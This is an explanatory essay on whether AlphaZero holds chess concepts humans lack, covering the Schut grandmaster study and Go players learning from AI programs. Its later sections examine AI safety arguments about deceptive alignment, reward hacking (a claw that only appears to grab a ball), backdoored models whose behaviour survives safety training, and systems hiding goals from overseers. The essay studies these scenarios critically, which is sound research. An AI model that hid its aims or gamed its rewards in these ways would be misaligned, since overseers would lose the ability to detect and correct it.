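The teachability test excludes any concept that the student can't learn from a small set of examples, even if AlphaZero depends on it in every game, so it gives an incomplete picture of what AlphaZero knows. Some concepts may require others that the student, an early checkpoint, hasn't formed yet, much as a player needs to know what the pieces are worth before they can judge a sacrifice. Others may take thousands of examples to learn. The remaining concepts are therefore biased towards what a weak network can learn quickly, and their teachability can't be used to estimate how teachable AlphaZero's concepts are in general.

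The bias may not closely match human limits either. The student shares AlphaZero's design and early training, so it may easily learn some ideas that a person would find almost impossible. But a grandmaster already has most of the chess concepts the student lacks, and might learn something the student could not.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

People may already know a teachable concept. To look for new ones, Schut and colleagues compare positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They run 17,184 positions of each kind through AlphaZero's network and put the activations in a table with one row per position and one column per activation.

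They first compare the ranks of the two tables. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the rows vary. If a layer had three activations and the third was always the sum of the other two, the rank would be at most 2, because the third adds no new direction.

| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
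| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer in the main body of the network, and layer 23 is in the policy head. In both layers, activations from AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than those from human games, by 412 directions in layer 19 (about 5%) and 227 in layer 23 (about 3%). Schut and colleagues use rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, so they take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. They search these two layers for those concepts.

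"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" considers the possibility that AlphaZero's games are simply more varied, since they tend to be longer, but argues against it because the rank of the raw input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. This is only a partial answer, because an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar pieces on familiar squares adds nothing to the rank of the input, although the later layers may respond to such arrangements.

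The rank is also sensitive to rare positions. A direction that appears once counts as much as one that appears in every game. Each position can raise the rank by at most one, so 412 unusual positions out of 17,184, or 2.4%, could in principle account for the whole difference in layer 19. Schut and colleagues used more positions than the layer has activations, so the sample size doesn't cap the rank, but another thousand human games might still add some of the missing directions.

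The ranks alone don't show how much the two sets overlap either. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games must have at least 412 directions that the human games lack, but the human games could also have many of their own.

### Scoring a concept for novelty

The filter itself works on one concept vector at a time. A method called singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions for each table, ordered by how strongly the activations extend along them. Schut and colleagues then try to rebuild the concept vector as a weighted sum of the first k directions from human games, and again from AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

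novelty = min ‖v − Σ β(i)u_h(i)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γ(i)u_a(i)‖²

Here u_h(i) and u_a(i) are the directions from human games and from AlphaZero's, and the weights β and γ are chosen to make each error as small as possible. (The article takes these directions from the matrix U of the decomposition. With positions as rows, the columns of U would have 17,184 entries, too many to rebuild a vector with 16,384, so it presumably means the other matrix, V.)

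In the three-activation example, the concept was (0, 0, −1). Suppose the first two directions from human games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first two from AlphaZero's games are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The human directions can't produce any of the concept vector, so the error is 1 whether k is 1 or 2. AlphaZero's first direction produces all of it with a weight of −1, so the error is 0. The novelty score is 1 for both values of k, and the concept passes.

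Schut and colleagues keep a concept only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error for every value of k they try. This filter removes 27.1% of the concepts that pass the teachability filter. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 remain after the teachability filter and about 17 after both. Setting k to each table's full rank would favour AlphaZero's games, whose table has the higher rank.

Nearly three quarters of the concepts that reach the novelty filter pass it, but this is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. The rule requires AlphaZero's error to be smaller but sets no minimum difference. The method also found the vectors in positions from AlphaZero's games, so they are likely to use activations that vary a lot in those games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage. A useful check would be to extract vectors from human games in the same way and count how many pass the same test.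 If a large share did, the score would be weak evidence of novelty.

### What human games can show about human concepts

A larger problem is that AlphaZero's network encodes both sets of games. The table for human games contains AlphaZero's computations on positions that people reached, and those players may have understood the positions quite differently. The novelty score therefore measures what human games contain, as AlphaZero encodes them, rather than what people can conceive.

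A familiar concept can look new because it is rare in human games. Grandmasters usually resign when they are clearly lost, so their games contain few of the positions that would have followed, although any of them could explain how to win from there. They may also understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock.

The filter can also make the opposite mistake and reject a concept that is new to humans, which is more serious for anyone looking for machine-only concepts. Suppose AlphaZero had a new way of judging ordinary middlegame positions. The network would compute it whenever such a position came up, including in human games. The directions from human games would then easily reconstruct the concept, and the filter would reject it. The method is therefore better suited to finding concepts about kinds of positions that people rarely reach than new ways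 of seeing common ones.

One improvement would be to encode the human games with a network trained to imitate human players, because its activations should be closer to the concepts people use. But comparing vectors between two networks is difficult because their activations don't correspond one to one, and the imitation network would still reflect only the moves people play.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty to people is partly subjective. A new concept may be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term compensation, and still be new in the kind of position where it applies. They chose the score because it avoids arguments about wording and gives the same answer whoever calculates it. But the score doesn't measure human knowledge, so a concept that passes both filters is best described as useful and unusual in human play.

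### Relating a new vector to known concepts

The surviving vectors have no descriptions, so Schut and colleagues fitted a graph that connects each new concept to known ones, including Stockfish's, to get some idea of what the vectors mean. The strength of a connection depends on how closely two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

In a graph linking new concepts to known ones, one new concept had positive connections to recapturing pieces and to White's space, and a negative connection ran from space back to the concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the plan is to gain space, which is easier when White has little of it. This explanation fits the prototypes they examined, but they proposed it after seeing the graph, and the graph can only show which known concepts the new one resembles.

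A vector may also combine several concepts. Schut (2025) examined this problem in her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, using networks trained on simple pictures of coloured shapes. As red and triangular shapes appeared together more often, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike. A standard measure of a concept's importance then gave "red" a higher score for a class defined by striped triangles. Vectors from AlphaZero could be mixed in the same way because chess concepts often occur together. For example, a player with more space usually has more mobile pieces.

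Schut also found that a concept vector may not carry over from one layer to the next. In an image classifier, she passed the vector for "striped" from one layer forward to a later one, and the result was inconsistent with the vector found there directly. A vector from AlphaZero's layer 19 may therefore represent something different from one found in layer 23, even if both came from the same pair of lines.

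Schut and colleagues think a truly new concept may need a new word. They showed grandmasters the prototypes as puzzles and, later, the lines AlphaZero had chosen, without naming or describing the concepts.

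## What grandmasters and other players learned

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn AlphaZero's concepts by recruiting four of the world's strongest chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. After studying AlphaZero's lines of play for an hour, all four chose its move more often than before. They probably learned something, but it may have been AlphaZero's general style rather than any particular concept. The ideas they saw were also mostly new combinations of familiar ones.

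### Three phases of puzzles

The players worked at home, in three phases:

1. They spent two hours solving puzzles from three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. For every puzzle they wrote down a move and their thoughts about the position.
2. They spent an hour studying the same puzzles alongside the lines that AlphaZero's search had explored most.
3. They spent two hours solving new puzzles from the same concepts.

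Each player received different concepts so that the study could cover more. An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move and did not give a wrong reason for it in their notes.

The journal article by Schut and colleagues gives each player's score, without saying which player is which:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
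| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16, so the later count seems to omit one puzzle.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That can't be the usual standard error across concepts. The change on each concept is a whole number of puzzles, and the 13 changes add up to 11. With eight rises and two falls, the pattern that varies least is five rises of two puzzles, three rises of one and two falls of one, and even this has a standard error of 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors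 above zero, and chance alone would produce a gain that large about 2% of the time. The improvement is probably not a fluke, but the evidence is much weaker than the article suggests.

Almost half of the gain came from the player who solved none of the first 12 puzzles. The other three together went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to solving 19 of 39.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

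One puzzle comes from a concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned. White has to decide where to put a bishop on move nine. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put it on g5 (written 9.Bg5), where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then goes to e3, which gives the same position as the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

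The difference looks trivial, but it matters a few moves later in one of the lines that Schut and colleagues examine:

1. Black castles, which puts the king behind the pawn on h6.
2. The two sides exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre.
3. Black moves the other knight to g4. This clears a diagonal, so that Black's bishop attacks White's queen.
4. White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight with a pawn.
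5. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

White has given up a queen, worth about nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, worth about six together. According to Schut and colleagues, White is still better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king vulnerable. If that pawn were on h7, White would be losing. This is probably because White's pawn left the h-file, the column at the edge of the board, when it captured the knight, so a rook can attack along that file, and Black's king can protect a pawn on h7 but not one on h6.

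The sacrifice is possible but does not occur in AlphaZero's main line. There, Black exchanges knights earlier, both queens stay on the board, and White is slightly better.

After studying these lines, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 clever because a Black pawn on h6 makes Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn work less well and gives White's own advancing pawns something to attack. Both are ordinary chess reasons, and neither involves the queen sacrifice.

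The same player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of four in the last. In one of the two solved puzzles, a white bishop ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn before White starts to play on the other side of the board. In the other, a black bishop moves to a square that discourages White from advancing a pawn. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with the help of small tactical threats. They acknowledge that it may not be clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. The player may therefore have grasped the concept, or only become more alert to quiet moves.

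### Space instead of material

Another concept is playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. In one such puzzle from the first phase, White is a pawn down and advances a pawn near the king instead of trying to win material back. The grandmaster who solved it understood the general plan but missed a later queen move that was part of it.

In the last phase, the same player got a new puzzle wrong. AlphaZero advanced a pawn to a4. The grandmaster rejected the move because Black could reply with a rook move that keeps its extra material. AlphaZero's calculations included this reply, but it evaluated the rook as misplaced on its new square. White then weakens Black's pawns by continuing to push the a-pawn.

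Schut and colleagues conclude that the player didn't learn this concept. They suggest that people put a higher priority on king safety, whereas in these puzzles White moves pawns away from the king or leaves the king in the centre. They add that the concept may be inherently difficult and take more examples to learn.

The failure may have had little to do with the concept, though. The player already knew that space can be worth a pawn, but made a mistake about one particular reply. Schut and colleagues noticed something similar in the last phase, where players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

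*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, suggests that strong players often recognize a concept in a position but reject the right move because they miss something several moves later. Weighing ideas against each other is also often harder than finding them. On this account, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well, not because they lacked the concepts. The 9.Bg5 puzzle fits this explanation, since provoking a pawn move is an old idea and the hard part is seeing that White can safely lose the queen four moves later.

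### Other reasons why the scores rose

The study had no control group. A player who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might start looking for stranger moves in every position, without understanding any concept better. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less of a concern with players at this level, who routinely look for unobvious moves. But even a world champion can't know in the first phase what sort of moves solve the puzzles, and knows this well by the last phase.

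Because each player studied different concepts, Schut and colleagues could also have tested every player on some concepts that only another player had studied. If scores had risen only on the concepts a player had studied, a general change in what the players looked for could not have explained the improvement.

The puzzles after the lesson were different from those before it, because the players had already seen the answers to the first set. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the phases at random, so neither set should be easier on average. But each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so luck could easily produce a difference of one or two on any single concept.

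Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good play. In one puzzle in the preprint, AlphaZero advances a pawn to force a draw. The grandmaster objected that many other moves also draw while giving the opponent a chance to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero has no reason to favor moves that invite mistakes, because it chooses moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself.

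Schut and colleagues selected puzzles without requiring AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, since that requirement would have left mostly tactical positions. Some of the answers they marked wrong may therefore have been as good as AlphaZero's. A player who had picked up AlphaZero's habits could also score higher without playing any better. It would be fairer to have a strong program estimate how much worse each answer is than the best move.

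Kramnik may have already known some of those habits, since he had studied AlphaZero's games for the earlier work on human concepts. The scores are anonymous, so readers can't check whether this affected his score.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. A larger study is hard to arrange because they wanted participants at the edge of human chess knowledge, and few people qualify.

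### New ideas or new combinations

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, these may not have been new. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine and apply known ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. The strategies behind 9.Bg5, for instance, are all known from other contexts, but using them together in these positions was surprising. Schut and colleagues still count such combinations as potentially novel, and they take the puzzles as a hint that superhuman knowledge exists.

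They suspect that part of the difference comes from three rules that chess manuals teach for the opening: control the centre, bring out your pieces and get your king to safety. People who have learned these rules look first at moves that follow them. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one puzzle, its plan includes returning a knight to its starting square before White has finished bringing out the other pieces. The grandmaster missed this idea but liked it afterwards.

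The players described some moves as "something new" and "not natural". But one player, who had wanted to sacrifice a bishop and then saw that AlphaZero preferred a quiet pawn move, judged the idea strong but still "within [the] human perspective".

In the graph that connects new concepts to known ones, the concept behind 9.Bg5 is linked to space and to recapturing pieces. The concept about space and material has a positive link to rook activity and a negative one to king safety. These links make sense in the puzzles, but they are weak evidence about whether the concepts are new. The preprint's graph of 791 concepts contains 29% of all possible links, so a typical concept is linked to more than 200 others, and some of those links are bound to look plausible. Measuring how well the known concepts together predict a new one would be more informative.

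Schut and colleagues' teaching method also favours familiar ideas. They chose grandmasters because AlphaZero's knowledge might lie just beyond theirs, close enough for them to learn. The players had an hour with 12 or 16 examples and no explanation. A strong player can learn a new combination of known ideas in that time, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn an idea with no familiar parts. If the players learned a concept, that suggests it was already close to what they knew. A concept that no grandmaster could learn would be a better candidate for a foreign one, but this study couldn't show whether players failed because the concept was foreign or because the puzzles were badly chosen.

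The puzzles described here seem to reflect deeper calculation and a better sense of when known ideas apply. None clearly involves a property of positions that no human player had identified.

### Move 37 and the surprise of experts

The most famous possible example of such a property is AlphaGo's move 37 in Go. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, and that AlphaGo's play seemed to violate long-standing traditions of the game.

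AlphaGo estimated that almost no human would play the move, but the figure doesn't explain why. Players might have considered such a move and misjudged the result, or a rule of thumb might have kept them from considering it at all. Neither explanation would require AlphaGo to have a concept that people lack.

Experts' astonishment is also weak evidence that a program has learned superhuman concepts. Deep Blue had only human concepts and a great deal of calculation, yet it astonished Kasparov in their 1997 match. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recalls the second game, in which the program first built up a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay. Kasparov was so surprised that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years.

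Move 37 may still rest on a machine-only concept, but only experiments on AlphaGo's network could show that it does.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger record of what people learn from superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the program's own choices, then compared the two. For this comparison they generated 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 per move. The method avoids a weakness of the chess study, because a player can choose a different move from the program's and still score nearly as well.

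Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break from traditional strategies and explore, and that exploring may have improved their decisions.

Other things changed in Go over the same years, so the timing alone can't show that the programs were responsible. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes further evidence from Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods came out. The improvement then passed half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more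 than older ones.

The second study was a natural experiment. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the open-source programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is fairly good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although the soldiers may also have had less time to practice.

Players can also make better moves without learning new concepts. A professional who memorises a program's favourite openings will play better moves and, at first, more moves that no human has played before, perhaps without knowing why they are good. Since move quality is also measured with a program, copying programs is a reliable way to score well.

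Human Go players were already moving towards the style of programs like AlphaGo Zero before they could learn from them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human games using a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program chose the same moves as the players more often in more recent games, and the agreement rose steeply after 2017. This history is less dramatic than the claim by Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, who said after losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017 that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

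*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) traces the history of Go openings. Its most recent period, from 2016 onwards, covers 31,559 games played by 1,852 people. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) cites Beheim for changes in openings that look less "alien" when compared with earlier history.

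### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

Brinkmann and colleagues also ran an experiment that tracked a machine's discovery as it spread. They recruited 1,155 people online and arranged them in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, machine players took three of the eight places in the first generation. The other 15 contained only people.

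Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes joined by links. Following a link changed the player's score by between −50 and +400 points, and players could see only the links leading out of nodes they had reached. A player could earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points by first accepting three losses of 50 to reach the links worth 400. The more obvious strategy of taking the best available link each time earned at most 10 × 200 = 2,000.

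In five minutes of practice, people completed six networks and the machine players completed 1,000. The machine players also learned the obvious strategy first, and found the better one only with more training.

From the second generation on, each player chose a teacher from five candidates in the previous generation, seeing their average scores but not whether they were people or machines. Players watched their teacher solve a network, repeated the solution and then tried the network themselves. After doing this four times, they solved four new networks as demonstrations for the next generation. No player was given the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

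In the human-only populations, only one of 600 participants discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that started with machine players, someone in the next generation learned it. Nine of these populations kept the strategy to the end, and the other six lost it.

In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90% of players chose a machine as their teacher and earned about 405 points more per network than players in the human-only populations. In the last generation, when nobody had learned directly from a machine for three generations, the lead was still about 229 points.

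The players also wrote down how they approached the task. After learning from others, about 40% of those in the mixed populations described the strategy of accepting losses, compared with 2% in the human-only populations. They could both explain the strategy and use it on new networks, which is better evidence of understanding than the grandmasters' puzzle scores.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last among people if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. In their simulations with artificial players, starting with machines brought no lasting benefit when players learned from a random member of the previous generation instead of the highest scorer.

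The experiment provides limited evidence about machine-only concepts because the strategy had to be easy to learn. In pilot versions, people found some strategies without help, while others required sequences of moves too long and exact for people to learn and pass on. Brinkmann and colleagues then chose a task in between. The nine successes out of 15 therefore come from a strategy chosen partly because people could learn it, much like the chess concepts that passed the teachability filter. The strategy is also easy to put into words. People had some idea that a loss can pay off later, but they missed the strategy because they avoided losses.

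Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, as an example of a discovery that has not spread in this way. It predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, but scientists have not yet gained a new intuition for protein folding from it. They can use its predictions without being able to work them out themselves.

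## Whether an AI could have goals its overseers cannot represent

Developers can study a dangerous tendency most safely while the system is still weak, but only if the tendency appears early in some mild form. Several lines of AI safety research together form an argument that some harmful goals would not appear in this way in weaker systems, because the goals depend on concepts that those systems and people lack. The game studies partly test this argument by showing when AlphaZero acquired certain concepts and what it used them for.

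### The argument

A goal is defined over a concept if the concept fixes what the goal is about. A central bank can aim for 2% inflation because it has the concept of inflation. A bank that tracked only the price of bread couldn't have that aim, although it might do some of the same things. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system can pursue only what it represents.
2. Only very capable systems represent certain concepts.
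3. A system that capable may also be able to hide its aims.
4. So a harmful goal defined over such a concept would have no weaker, visible forerunner. Weaker systems couldn't have the goal, and the first systems that could have it might not show it.

The argument works only if systems can hide their aims by the time they acquire the concept. Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale. If the concept appears at a lower level than the ability to hide aims, systems between the two levels can have the goal but can't hide it, and overseers get their warning.

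It also requires that the goal have no simpler version. If a simpler version of the concept appears at some level below h, a system could have a harmful goal based on that version and be unable to hide that goal. This wouldn't be the same goal, but it would still be a warning. Capability doesn't lie on one scale, so these levels only illustrate what the evidence would have to establish.

### Who defends its parts

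*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) provides much of the groundwork for this question. It considers systems that, like chatbots, learn first from large amounts of data and then from people's feedback. By its definition, a system plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the system favours.

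The main example is PlaNet, a program with three learned parts. One estimates the current situation, one predicts what an action will lead to, and one predicts the reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and favours those with the highest predicted reward. If the part that predicts reward has learned a reliable representation of some desirable outcome, that outcome counts as one of PlaNet's goals.

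Ngo and colleagues then cite AlphaZero to show that a real planning system has learned robust representations of outcomes, such as king safety. The concepts they mention are human ones, so the citation doesn't support the idea that an AI could have goals people can't represent.

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" predicts that AI systems will cope well with unfamiliar situations because they have learned robust, high-level representations, and that their goals will probably use the same representations. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French, which suggests that it had learned some representation of obedience that wasn't tied to one language.

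People may be unable to represent a system's goals if those goals use its best concepts and people lack those concepts. But Ngo and colleagues' examples of harmful goals are easy to state in human terms. They include being as convincing as possible, acquiring resources and maximising the reward that a supervisor records.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines form different concepts, and expect the difference to grow as machines become superhuman. They describe the concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero as "alien, but learnable".

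### Acting on a concept without having it

The definition that Ngo and colleagues use almost guarantees that a system can pursue only what it represents, because a system can't choose an action by predicting an outcome it can't represent.

AlphaZero's value estimate began to depend clearly on king safety and mobility at about the point in training when probes became able to read these concepts from its activations. This timing is consistent with AlphaZero using the concepts to evaluate positions, but it shows only that two correlations appeared together.

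A system that searches can also behave as though it had a goal defined over a concept that its network lacks. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments on Hex, the program with search began to protect bridges before its network showed much sign of the bridge concept, perhaps because the search calculated the right reply each time. This could help overseers, because the behaviour might appear before the network learns the concept.

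Weaker systems can also pursue a rough stand-in for the intended goal. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use. It had learned to pursue keys, which are simpler to represent than the number of keys the remaining boxes require.

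Weaker systems may be unable to have a particular goal but still do some of the harm that goal would lead to. A developer looking for early warnings would care about that harm whether or not the same goal caused it.

### Concepts that arrive late

Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, because they wanted concepts that the program had learned late. Their teachability test suggests that a player need not be very strong to have such concepts. Early checkpoints that rarely chose AlphaZero's moves in a concept's prototypes learned to do so in unseen prototypes after brief training on examples. These checkpoints had the same design and size as the finished network, so their earlier failures came from a lack of training.

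Some of that improvement may have been general, and the test may have discarded concepts that a weak network can't learn. But for the concepts that passed, the fact that they appeared late in training is poor evidence that a weaker system couldn't represent them. If someone had already found these concepts, a developer could teach them to a weaker AI system and use it as an overseer.

The puzzles described so far seem to combine ideas people already know in new ways. Someone who knows those ideas can state a goal defined over the combination, even if they would never have thought to look for it.

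Much therefore depends on what "cannot represent" means. The overseer may not have thought of a concept, but would grasp it if someone pointed it out. Or any description of the concept may be too long for people to use in practice. Hewitt and colleagues allow that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, but they compare relying on such descriptions to having no word for "house" and explaining what a house is every time. In the most extreme case, people couldn't learn the concept at all.

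The game studies provide evidence only for concepts that nobody had thought of, and that kind of ignorance is the easiest to fix. This evidence may still be enough to support the argument about missing warnings, because overseers don't look for goals based on a concept they haven't thought of.

Hewitt and colleagues support their claim that the gap will widen by pointing out that, by definition, people don't yet know how to do what they can't do. This is true, but a gap in skill needn't come from a gap in concepts. Deep Blue could do something no person could, using only concepts its programmers had written down.

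### Hiding an aim

AlphaZero provides no evidence about whether capable systems would hide their aims. Its input described a chessboard and contained nothing about the people who trained it, so it could not learn that anyone was checking its behaviour and had no incentive to behave differently if they were. The evidence has to come from systems that have information about their own situation.

Ngo and colleagues call this situational awareness. It includes knowing that one is an AI system, how people train such systems, and what behaviour supervisors are looking for. In their tests, an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of their questions on these topics. Answering questions is easier than using the knowledge unprompted, which hiding an aim would require.

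Their account of how hiding could arise begins with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how people assign it. In one experiment, people gave feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to have grabbed the ball. The system didn't need situational awareness to do this, but one that understood its training could choose to exploit flaws only when it expected nobody to notice.

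A system with a long-term harmful goal would have another reason to behave well. A high reward makes people more likely to trust the system and release it, and makes training less likely to change the goal, because training strengthens whatever led to the reward. Ngo and colleagues call good behaviour for these reasons deceptive alignment.

An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the goal's horizon matters. Suppose that misbehaving during training earns 1 point per episode under the system's goal, but training removes that goal after ten episodes. Behaving well earns nothing during training but preserves the goal for 1,000 episodes after release, each worth 1 point. If the goal covers only the current episode, the system misbehaves to earn 1 point instead of 0, and training removes the goal. A system whose goal covers the total across all episodes behaves well until release,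 because that earns 1,000 points instead of 10.

The calculation requires that the system can tell training from release and knows that training might change it. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave well during training and badly once the date in the input showed that training was over. Later safety training often failed to remove this behaviour from the largest models. The experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not that it would arise without researchers deliberately training it in.

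In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25% that a model would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later. This is a personal judgement, and it assumes that developers use standard methods to train the model on long, varied, real-world tasks until it pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. Such a strategy doesn't require unfamiliar concepts, since a system could hide a goal that its overseers would understand.

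The argument also requires that the system be able to hide its goal by the time it learns the unfamiliar concept. The attacks on KataGo give an indirect reason to take this possibility seriously. The attacking program was a poor Go player, yet it exploited a gap in the concepts of a superhuman one, so exploiting another system's blind spot may take much less general ability than expected. But the attacker could practise repeatedly against a fixed copy of its opponent, whereas a system that tried something similar on its overseers might get caught on an early attempt.

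### Crude versions that come first

AlphaZero's training counts against the argument. The program learned to value material before king safety or mobility, and its first concept of material was crude. If goals develop the way the concepts they use do, crude goals should appear before subtle ones. For example, a system that would one day seek a form of influence people have no word for might first try to get money or computing power, which people would notice.

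In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report a similar pattern for short-term and long-term play. Kramnik thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win something within a few moves, before positional play, which brings benefits much later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained policy head gives every move about the same probability, so the search spreads over many moves and can't go deep. Once the network has learned to give the worst moves a low probability, the search can go deeper, and the program can start to evaluate long-term plans.

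To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones, and the checkpoints at 32,000 and 64,000 steps played each other 1,000 times in each group. The later version was stronger by an estimated 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the corresponding scores, 89.1% and 87.7%, are close enough that chance could explain it. The evidence for this order is therefore mostly Kramnik's impression and the explanation for it. If the order also holds for goals, overseers might see a short-term version of a harmful aim before a system could plan for the long-term one.

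Ngo and colleagues think reward hacking may be crude and easy to detect at first. They are more worried about what happens after supervisors penalise it. The system may stop misbehaving, or it may learn which kinds of misbehaviour go unnoticed, and supervisors will find it hard to tell which has happened. On this account, early reward hacking would be a visible warning, but its disappearance wouldn't be good evidence that the problem had gone away.

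Defenders of the argument can also reply that AlphaZero's idea of material improved because versions that misjudged exchanges lost games, and training changed the network in response. A hidden goal would lead to good behaviour during training and earn a high reward, so training would have nothing to correct. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a long-term version of a harmful goal could survive this way even if training would have removed a short-term version.

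A system might also form a goal based on a refined concept without first having a cruder version of that goal. As a rule of thumb, Ngo and colleagues expect training to favour goals that correlate more consistently with reward. A refined concept usually predicts reward better than a crude one, so a system could adopt a goal based on the refined concept as soon as it learned that concept. If the system could already hide its aims, overseers would see no sign of the change.

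The game studies offer some evidence that a flaw may stay crude if training doesn't correct it. KataGo still misjudged rings of stones after self-play, and the mistake never became subtle. But this was a mistake about the board rather than a goal, and KataGo had no incentive to conceal it.

Game results didn't automatically correct all of AlphaZero's errors. In 80% of its self-play games, McGrath and colleagues let the program resign when its value head gave it an expected score of 5% or less. If the value head wrongly rated a certain kind of position as lost, the program would resign, the game would count as a loss, and the result would seem to confirm the rating. Correcting such errors therefore depended partly on the other 20% of games, which the program played to the end whatever the value head estimated.

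The order in which AlphaZero learned its concepts is a reason to expect that goals will have forerunners if they affect performance in ways measured during training. It provides little evidence about goals that are undetectable in training, which are the goals the argument concerns.

### Ends and means in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's concepts seem to have guided its plans without changing their final aim, which is a more basic problem with using it as evidence about goals. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues distinguish the final aim of every plan, which is the best possible result, from intermediate aims, which depend on the position and might be to capture a certain piece or control more of the board. They looked for concepts behind the intermediate aims.

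Known concepts can steer AlphaZero's plans. When its activations were pushed along the vector for a strategic theme, AlphaZero could solve more puzzles that called for that theme. The vectors that had worked best on unseen positions gave the largest improvement. But even if such a push makes the network play more moves of a certain kind, its goal is still to win at chess.

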